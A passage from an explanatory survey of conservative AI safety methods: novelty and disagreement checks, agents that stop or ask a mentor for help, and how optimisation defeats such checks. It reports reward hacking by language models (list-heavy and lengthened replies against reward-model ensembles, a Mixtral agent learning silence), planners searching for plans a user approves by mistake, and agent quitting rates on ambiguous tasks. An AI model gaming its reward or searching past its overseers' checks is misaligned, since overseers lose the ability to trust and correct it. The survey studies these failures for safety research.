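DOSER would therefore give a bonus to an unfamiliar shortcut between two well-known places, but not to an unfamiliar step that leads somewhere unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues report that it does better than earlier methods, especially on recordings of mediocre behaviour.

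DOSER's weak point is its third network, which must predict the result of an action unlike any in its training data. Suppose every recording shows a robot on level ground. The network may predict that a step off a ledge also ends on level ground, and DOSER would then accept the step because it appears to lead somewhere familiar. Several such networks might disagree about the ledge, but only if some had learned that the ground can end.

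### What decides between them

Which method works better depends mostly on how varied the recordings are. If they show one competent policy doing the intended task, imitation or a support constraint gets most of the available reward, and small ensembles are risky because their members can share the same errors. MOPO also does poorly on narrow data. On a Hopper dataset that was half expert data, it scored 23.7, while Yu and colleagues list 111.9 for plain imitation. Varied but mediocre recordings favour ensembles, which can find better actions than the recorded ones. A new goal may require going beyond the data, and then the result depends on how well the model extrapolates.

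Computation is a smaller obstacle than Fujimoto and colleagues expected. On one graphics card, a round of training took 21 seconds with the usual two value networks, 31 seconds with EDAC's 50, and 44 seconds with 500.

Choosing how cautious to be is harder. Every method has a setting for this, such as $\Phi$, $\lambda$, $N$ or $\eta$, and the best value varies between datasets. Yu and colleagues tried several settings for each standard dataset and reported the best final score, which meant running the resulting policies in the simulator. A hospital can't test several treatment policies on patients to choose $\lambda$, so a method that works with one fixed setting may be more useful there than one that scores higher after tuning. Fujimoto and colleagues used the same settings for BCQ in all their main tests. Neggatu and colleagues also used fixed settings across the walking robots and let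 $f$ adjust to the recordings, but they had to choose a new measure of variety for the mazes because a maze gives a reward only at the goal.

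## Stopping or asking for help in the middle of a task

Unlike most offline learners, some systems can stop partway through a task when uncertain, or hand it over to someone who knows what to do.

When a system stops or asks for help matters because each action affects the situation it faces next. Suppose a system copies an expert and gets a share $\varepsilon$ of its actions wrong in the situations the expert encounters. One mistake can take it to a situation the expert never encountered, where it may get every remaining step wrong. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) cite a result by Ross and Bagnell that the average number of errors in a task of $T$ steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, only about one run in ten contains a mistake, but the upper limit on the average is 10 errors per run.

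Stopping before the first mistake also prevents the later ones, but it can do harm, for example if a car stops on a motorway. Handing over to a person avoids that harm only if someone is available and can still recover the situation.

### Stopping at the first disagreement

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel et al.) adapts Rejectron to systems that copy an expert. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, plus recordings of only the expert's situations in a new environment. The new environment may respond to actions completely differently from the training environment.

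The algorithm outputs a policy $\pi$ and a rule for stopping. Let $\tau$ be the step at which the system stops, $H$ the number of steps in the task, and $J_N(\pi,\tau)$ the average cost that $\pi$ runs up in the new environment before stopping. Writing $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy, the two requirements are

$$\Pr_{\text{training}}[\tau \le H] \le \epsilon, \qquad J_N(\pi,\tau) - J_N(\pi^*,\tau) \le \epsilon.$$

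Completeness means that the system rarely stops in the training environment. Soundness means that, until it stops in the new environment, it does almost as well as the expert would have.

If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, SeqRejectron works as follows:

1. Keep every policy that matches all the recorded actions.
2. Choose one of these policies to follow.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of rivals from the other surviving policies.
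4. Follow the chosen policy until any rival would act differently, then stop before acting.

For example, suppose a robot learns to collect boxes by copying a warehouse worker. The worker takes small boxes and leaves large ones, which would tip the trolley over. In the training warehouse, every small box is red and every large box is blue, so "take red boxes", "take small boxes" and "take boxes that are red or small" all fit. The robot follows "red", with the other two rules as rivals. In a new warehouse it meets five boxes:

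| Step | Box | "Red" (the robot's policy) | "Small" | "Red or small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small, red | take | take | take |
| 2 | large, blue | leave | leave | leave |
| 3 | small, red, on a striped floor | take | take | take |
| 4 | large, red | take | leave | take |
| 5 | small, blue | leave | take | take |

The robot acts correctly at the first three steps, although a novelty rule might have stopped it at the unfamiliar striped floor. At step 4, the hypothesis "small" disagrees, so the robot stops before touching the large box. If the only rival hypothesis had been "red or small", the robot would have taken that box, and the first disagreement would have come too late to prevent this.

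Adding every surviving policy as a rival isn't a good solution either, because an odd one such as "small, unless the floor is striped" would stop the robot needlessly at step 3.

### Why a few rivals are enough

The robot doesn't know which policy is the worker's, so the rival policies must make the robot stop in time whichever policy that is. Goel and colleagues prove that about $1/\rho$ rival policies are enough if the robot may stop too late on a fraction $\rho$ of the recorded runs.

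The proof uses a game in which one player picks a surviving policy and the other picks a set of $K$ surviving policies. The first player wins a run if their policy disagrees with the robot's policy before any policy in the set does. If the first player picks at random, the second can draw all $K$ policies from the same distribution. Each of the $K+1$ policies is then equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the first player wins at most $1/(K+1)$ of the time.

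The minimax theorem implies that one random way of choosing the set works against every surviving policy, including the expert's. With 20 rivals, the robot stops too late on fewer than 5% of the recorded runs on average. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of surviving policies.

Because the result is an average over random sets, SeqRejectron draws several sets and combines them. With $n$ recordings from each environment and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the limits on the stopping rate and on the regret, measured as a share of the largest possible cost, shrink roughly like

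$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 policies and 95% confidence, 10,000 recordings of each kind limit the stopping rate to 12% and the regret to 49%. A million of each lower these limits to 1.1% and 4.8%. If Rejectron were applied separately at each step, the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the task's length. SeqRejectron doesn't need more recordings for longer tasks if the same policy applies at every step and the largest possible loss stays fixed.

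The recordings from the new environment show where the surviving policies would disagree. They must come from the expert because the robot follows the expert's path until its first mistake, and disagreement among the policies has to reveal that mistake. Goel and colleagues suggest dashcam footage from a new city, which shows the road but not the driver's steering commands. If no expert has been to the new environment, there are no such recordings and the guarantee doesn't apply.

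When experts vary their actions, a single difference between policies may mean little, so the system adds the differences up. If its own policy gives action $a$ probability $p(a)$ and a rival gives it $q(a)$, that step adds

$$1 - \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}.$$

The system adds up the differences between its policy and each rival at every step, and stops when any rival's total passes a threshold. If the policy gives two actions a 50% chance each and a rival gives them 60% and 40%, the two differ by about 0.005 per step, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop the system at step 99. The general guarantee is also weaker than the one for experts who don't vary their actions. Halving its limits can take 32 times as many training recordings, compared with four times for those experts.

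The safety claim assumes realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is among the candidates. Goel and colleagues also give a version for when it isn't. Let $\Delta$ be the chance that the best candidate's actions differ from the expert's at some point in a run, in whichever environment this is more likely. The limits in this version include a term proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so a 1% chance adds about 10 percentage points before constant factors.

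### What happens after the system stops

Soundness doesn't account for the harm of leaving a task unfinished, and completeness doesn't limit how often the system stops in the new environment. A car could satisfy both requirements by stopping on every trip in a new city.

Goel and colleagues therefore also consider a system that hands over to the expert when it stops. They compare the cost of the whole run with the expert's cost when acting alone, including any damage that results from handing over a car that is already skidding. If the expert's results vary little, the guarantee for this system can improve faster with more data than the guarantee for one that simply stops.

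The experiment tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. The learner trained on 30 landings without wind and also had 30 recordings of the expert flying in wind, which didn't include the expert's actions. It picked three rival policies that fitted the training data reasonably well and disagreed most with its own policy in wind. At a suitable threshold, it almost never handed over control in still air but often did in wind, which brought its performance closer to the expert's. The test didn't include a novelty rule, so it doesn't show whether one would have detected the wind just as well.

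### Letting the leading models decide when to ask

If a mentor is present from the start, the system can ask as it goes and doesn't need earlier recordings. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can let a mentor choose any of its actions. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes. It keeps the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability, and chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable of them.

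To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's result beats the worst case for its own plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

Suppose an event $E$, such as an explosion, has never happened. The agent's collection includes a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts no reward ever again. Observations made before $E$ can't distinguish this model from the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the model, and any plan that would cause $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or defers. The chance that it ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

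$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gave to the model in which $E$ ends all reward. If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires $\beta$ to be 99.999999%.

The designer doesn't have to list the possible disasters, but the agent also becomes wary of harmless new events, because its collection includes models in which those events end all reward. As with the "familiar" rule for tanks, including such models makes disagreement act like a novelty check. How strongly the agent avoids a new event depends on the probability it gave to the model in which that event ends all reward.

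In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter can't say how many questions this takes, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple collections of models. The safety claim assumes that the collection contains both the true model of the world and the models in which new events end all reward, and that the mentor doesn't cause the disaster.

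Cohen and colleagues apply a similar idea to imitation, where the system only has to predict what a demonstrator would do. It keeps the leading models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks with whatever probability is left:

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \in \text{leading}} \pi(a).$$

If one model gives a probability of 0.7 to going left and 0.3 to going right, and another gives 0.5 to each, the system goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If the models are certain of different actions, it always asks, as a KWIK learner would. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the system is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action without asking.

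The price in questions has a limit, but a very loose one. A model counts as leading if its probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of all models ranked at or above it. If $w$ is the true model's initial probability and $|A|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

and the chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading set is at most $\alpha/w$. With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, that chance is at most 1%, but the limit on the sum is about 5 quadrillion.

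The system asked for help far less in a toy example about a travel agency, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It had about half a million models of the employee it was copying. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The true model was among those it had, as the theory requires. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in many settings, because any computer model will differ somewhat from a real demonstrator.

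### Asking when no similar case has come up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted to avoid calculating probabilities for complicated models of the world. They assume instead that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. For some constant $L$,

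$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the safe actions in others. With $L = 1$, each wrong action adds an average of 1 in 40,000 to the risk of catastrophe. If the agent asks in 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest, it makes about 450,000 mistakes in a million steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, though the mentor would have been safe throughout. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

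They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm gives each policy in this set a weight and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. It uses the weights to propose an action, then finds the closest earlier situation in which the agent asked and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks. It also occasionally asks at random to keep updating the weights.

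The set of policies limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each one does. For example, with $L = 1$ and a cut-off of 0.001, five mistakes would add at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk.

The combined guarantee is that the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the task gets longer. If situations have $n$ dimensions and the task has $T$ steps, the limit on questions grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, the limit on the extra risk is still about 50%.

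*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards and can never start again. In one example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading permanently to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell", and can't tell which is which without a mentor. With a mentor, the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor both grow at most like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps in $n$ dimensions. For ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000 questions, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

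The safety claim in both papers depends on the distance measure as well as on the set of policies. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, the measure must treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The agent doesn't need to know how the measure works, but it must receive exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also note that a mentor may not be available.

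### Agents that ask too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of asking for help in CoinRun, the video game from Armstrong and colleagues' test. The player trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then played 1,000 new levels where it could be elsewhere. When the player asked for help, a second player, trained on levels like the new ones, chose its action.

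Asking always helped, but players that asked when unsure of their next action did worse than players that asked at random. They mostly asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin. A novelty detector applied to the player's internal features did about as well as random asking, and it triggered requests at moments unrelated to the coin's appearance.

To see how much better a player could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for when to ask for help directly on the new levels. The rule that received the full picture triggered requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule that received only the player's internal features triggered them more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was visible (6.1%), because it had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the player's features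 don't represent the coin.

The experiment didn't test disagreement between policies. A second policy that went for the coin could have stopped the player in time by disagreeing with it, but one built on the same features probably couldn't have found the coin either.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a broader test in which an agent could hand control to an expert and later take it back. The agent couldn't practise with the expert beforehand. The researchers chose between handover rules by simulating the handover in the training environment, with the trained agent as the expert and a less-trained copy as the novice. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a rule trained with the expert in the test environment.

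Agents based on language models can also stop if their instructions tell them to. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as giving "Alice Smith" access to a house when it was unclear which Alice Smith the user meant. Allowing the agents to quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a 0-to-3 scale. Telling them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, while their average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. The table compares four models before and after the stronger instruction.

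| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

These agents relied on their own judgement instead of a measure of disagreement or novelty, so the gains aren't guaranteed. Another language model scored the results. Every task contained a hidden risk, so the test doesn't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a safe task.

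## When the system itself chooses the inputs

Most of the tests so far measured how often a check fails on inputs that arrive from outside. A planner is a harder case, because it searches through many options for one that scores well and passes the check. Suppose the check wrongly passes one bad option in 10,000. It will almost certainly reject a single bad option from outside, but if a planner considers a million bad options, about 100 will pass.

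Those 100 bad options matter more when the planner takes the highest-scoring option than when it chooses at random from everything that passed. Suppose 1,000 good options also pass, so a random choice would be bad about 9% of the time. The good options' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bad options' scores have the same average but a standard deviation of 3, because the planner's estimates are less accurate for them. The highest good score is then about 3.2 and the highest bad score about 7.5, so the planner almost always takes a bad option. With a check ten times as accurate, only 10 bad options would pass, but one of them would still have the highest score about 78% of the time.

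Training can also act as a search. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a language model trained to get high scores from a reward model may start producing replies that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

### Options that look typical

A search can get past a novelty check by finding an option that is ordinary in every property the check measures and extreme in one it doesn't measure. Suppose a planner looks for the cheapest paint, and the check measures colour, thickness and drying time. If a toxic additive makes paint cheaper, the planner may choose a paint that is average on all three measures and full of the additive. A stricter cut-off would only bring the colour, thickness and drying time closer to average. Taylor and colleagues quote a general warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system optimising some variables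 will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

The designer could let a program learn which features to measure. Taylor and colleagues consider using an autoencoder for this, a network that compresses each example into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They warn that the autoencoder may have its own edge cases, strange objects that it treats as matching the training data.

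Later work supports this worry. Many anomaly detectors use an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a novelty score, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data. Suppose all the training points lie on a line between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the autoencoder stores the average of the two coordinates and outputs it twice. It turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), an error of about 0.7. But it reproduces (1000, 1000) exactly, so a planner that selects for large numbers could choose that point and get a novelty score of zero.

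A detector can also be too sensitive. Taylor and colleagues discuss training a critic to tell the system's products from real examples. The system may be much better at detecting small differences than at avoiding them. For example, if a system that makes screwdrivers couldn't get the exact shade of paint used on the real ones, the critic could reject every screwdriver it made.

Novelty penalties have nevertheless worked well under moderate search. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each problem and returned the one with the highest score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. The table gives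 the percentage of correct answers. "Best" means the number of answers per problem at which the reward model did best.

| Problems | Reward model, best | Reward model, 512 answers | Reward model with novelty penalty, 512 | Novelty score alone, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

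Without the penalty, accuracy eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which more search brings no real gain. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best.

The result depended on what the small network was trained to predict. When Yu, Wu and Block replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K never rose above 74.9% when choosing among 512 answers. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers. Part of the gain may have come from formatting, since in one of the paper's examples the penalty ruled out a long, wrong answer that did not follow the requested format.

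This search also put fairly little pressure on the predictor, because all 512 answers were ordinary samples from the language model and no step looked for answers that would fool the predictor. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, applied more pressure by training language models directly to score highly on a reward model. Across four models and 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward model had unusually large Mahalanobis distances from replies written before this training. Penalising the distance during training reduced the exploitation.

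The reward model discards information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. This removes a lot of irrelevant variation from the distance, but it could also remove information about a dangerous property that never varied in the preference data. No distance computed from the remaining features could then reveal that property.

### Errors that all the hypotheses share

The strict disagreement rule keeps its zero-error guarantee when a planner searches for inputs, as long as the correct rule is among the hypotheses. The guarantee already allows an adversary to choose the inputs, and a planner can't choose worse ones, so no bad option passes however many the planner considers.

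If the correct rule is not among the hypotheses, the result depends on how their errors overlap. Suppose each of four hypotheses wrongly approves one bad option in ten. If their errors are independent, all four approve one bad option in 10,000, which again leaves 100 out of a million. Four more independent hypotheses would reduce this to one in 100 million, and the search would probably find no bad option that passes. But if every hypothesis of this kind wrongly approves the same one in 100,000 bad options, ten in the million will pass however many hypotheses the designer adds. The sunlit tractor is such an option for a planner searching for something that both "type" and "brightness" label Soviet.

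Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors of this sort in reward models. They pretrained five networks from different random starting points and turned each into a reward model. When a system used the average of the five scores to choose among candidate summaries, its choices beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it used a single reward model. But language models trained against the ensemble still exploited it. Lists made up about 8% of the replies in one set of preference data, but roughly 50% of the model's replies after training. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, to penalise disagreement, made little difference.

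Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and recommend methods that measure the shift from that data directly. Such methods might catch some of these exploits, but a novelty check on single replies would probably miss the lists, because a single list is ordinary if 8% of the training replies are lists. To detect their unusual frequency, a check would have to compare whole batches, as URejectron does.

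Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses shared errors. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

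The common error $c$ doesn't appear in the second formula, and no other calculation from the scores can recover it. If every judge overrates a reply by one point, the scores are the same as for a reply that is one point better and rated correctly. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a correct answer.

They also limit how much the best of $K$ candidates can be overrated. If the average error has variance $v$ and its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected overstatement is at most

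$$\sqrt{2v \ln K},$$

apart from any error that is the same for every candidate. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. For a search over a million candidates, the limit is 5.3 with one judge, 4.2 with four and 3.7 with an unlimited number. The limit grows slowly with search: for four judges, going from 32 candidates to a million only doubles it. Much worse results are possible if large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts.

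In one test, four real judges reduced the variance of the average error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would have. In another, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths questions. The plain average chose a correct answer 12 times, a version with a disagreement penalty did so 13 times, and the best single judge did so 9 times. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, and only 3% of them were correct, so these differences are little evidence about stronger systems.

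### Closing the loopholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky recognised the problem when he proposed conservative concepts. He writes on Arbital that if designers rely on conservatism to prevent a disaster, it must have no loopholes, because a powerful search will look for any dangerous option that still counts as conservative. He thinks the central idea may be simple enough to have none, but he doesn't assume so and suggests two repairs.

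One safeguard is to flag unusual steps in a plan and have the user check them before the system acts. This helps only if the dangerous step counts as unusual, and a plan that exploits a loophole in the definition of "unusual" contains nothing to flag. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* also lists general problems with asking users, such as deciding which questions matter most and making sure the system doesn't manipulate the person who answers.

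A search can also find mistakes in the user's judgement. In a discussion on the same page, Paul Christiano argued that a classifier could identify most instructions that a person would strongly object to. He accepted that this might fail if the system optimised its plans to get past the classifier, but thought no system should be designed to do that. Yudkowsky expected a system seeking approval to end up doing something similar, by finding a fatal plan that the user would approve by mistake.

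The risk therefore depends largely on whether the system searches for plans that the user will approve. If it chooses a plan for other reasons and asks once, the chance that the user approves a harmful plan is just the user's error rate. If it proposes a new plan after each refusal, small error rates add up. A user who wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans has a 63% chance of approving at least one of 100 such plans.

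Yudkowsky's other repair is to treat an option as exceptional, and therefore not conservative, if it is the only one that both passes the ordinary check and has the special property the system is searching for. But he points out that any planned event is special because the system planned it. Among the 1,100 options that passed in the opening example, exactly one has the highest score. If the system rejects it for that reason, the next one becomes the highest, and so on until none are left.

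A score limit avoids this regress but isn't enough in that example. If the system rejected every option scoring above 4, about five bad options would still outscore the best good one, so the planner would also have to stop picking the highest-scoring option. Choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth would give it a bad option about 29% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice from everything that passed. Taylor and colleagues call the broader aim mild optimisation, meaning that a system should achieve its goal fairly well without trying as hard as possible. They note that it isn't clear how to measure how hard a system is optimising.

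### Staying close to earlier behaviour

Developers often limit the search by penalising a system for departing from a trusted policy, which is a kind of novelty rule for behaviour. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), keeping the situations a system visits close to those of the original policy can prevent reward hacking while improving true performance.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case in which such conservatism seemed to backfire. They trained three versions of the language model Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A setting called $\beta$ determined how closely each version had to stay to the original. They then trained each version further to get high average scores from three smaller reward models, and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K.

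To measure damage, they divide the reward score and accuracy each by its initial value, then subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They add up this difference over training, counting only the periods when it is positive.

| Conservatism ($\beta$) | Damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative version's replies were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative version's (a distance of 0.163 versus 0.175), but the reward models disagreed more about them. Disagreement therefore correctly identified the most conservative version as the one with the most measured damage, whereas a distance check would have rated it the safest.

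This is weak evidence, though. There were only three settings, with no error bars, and three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training, which by its formula means accuracy held up better than the reward score. In the least conservative run it fell to about −3 million, which suggests one of the initial values was close to zero. The same $\beta$ also set the strength of a penalty during the second stage of training, so the comparison changed two things at once.

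The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes replies less varied, but their measure of unpredictability was almost the same for all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. In their appendix, they derive the opposite of the relationship they set out to prove. The second stage maximised the average reward without penalising disagreement or refusing unfamiliar replies, so the experiment didn't test either rule directly. At most, it gives a reason to doubt that a conservative starting point will protect a system that later optimises a flawed reward.

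*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general argument. Developers usually have only a model that imitates the trusted policy, and the imitator must allow for behaviour it can't rule out. For any model of a person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that the person will maximise reward whatever the consequences. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the change takes 20 extra bits to describe, an ideal imitator that favours simple models still gives the second model about a millionth of the first model's probability. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward, and its total penalty for departing from the imitator is at most about 20 bits, however long it continues.

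In a test with the language model Mixtral, an agent played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A fixed limit controlled how far the agent could depart from Mixtral's ordinary behaviour. Under the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing either. GPT-3.5 rated the ordinary model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons.

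Even the smaller budget, which allowed behaviour that Mixtral would produce in about one conversation in 22,000, led the agent towards empty replies. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep silent even that often, so the agent had probably exploited an error in the imitation. They think silence was probably the best strategy for earning reward. But silence is simple to describe whether or not it maximises reward, so the test doesn't confirm the theory's claim that behaviour is simple to describe because it maximises reward. It does show that training can amplify a simple pattern that the imitator hasn't ruled out.

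The proposed solution uses disagreement to decide what counts as familiar. It replaces the ordinary imitator with the cautious imitator from Cohen's earlier work. As long as the true model is among its leading ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person does. Any behaviour that stays within the budget for the cautious imitator therefore also stays within it for the real person, so a search can't find an exception. The agent must ask for help when the leading models disagree too much to leave it an acceptable action.

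Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

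## What it costs to refuse everything unfamiliar

A system that never goes beyond what a trusted person might have done can't do work that nobody has done before, and people increasingly want capable systems for such work. *Open No More* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics. A system that refused every task unlike those already completed would have refused to work on any of these problems.

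Judging the loss by open problems overstates it, because most everyday requests are more routine. But any fixed idea of what is familiar goes out of date. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the missing details of one of his proofs, but less than five years later, AI systems were finding the proofs themselves.

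### New results from familiar steps

One of the October results shows how hard it can be to tell whether a task is unfamiliar. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that for some fixed $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with a faster algorithm. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's version without human input, using 14 million output tokens.

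The result was new. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds had relied on the hypothesis, and they show that a weaker assumption can support the usual kind of argument instead. The algorithm has no practical use, and its value was in what researchers learned. For one family of formulas, Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reduced the size at which its proved running time beats the best older methods, but only to about $2^{420}$ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

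The techniques, however, were mostly old. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables, in which each pair of tables shares a string of bits. It rewrites the condition that the tables agree on these strings as a sum of positive and negative terms that are each easy to compute. This step uses the eight-square identity, an algebraic result from the early nineteenth century. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the smaller network.

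Majdoddin also asked whether the method was equivalent to older ones. With up to three tables, it gives nothing beyond matrix multiplication. With four, if matrix multiplication can be as fast as theory allows, it takes about $N^{23/6}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of possible strings on each connection. That is fewer than the two older families of methods can achieve, since they need at least $N^4$.

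What is familiar also changes over time. By 28 November, Cook (2026) had reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that needs no advanced background. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves.

Anthropic's account of another result, a lower bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, describes the individual steps in more detail. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, and they ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. Running a command or checking a number is routine, so a novelty rule applied to each step separately would probably have stopped very little of this work.

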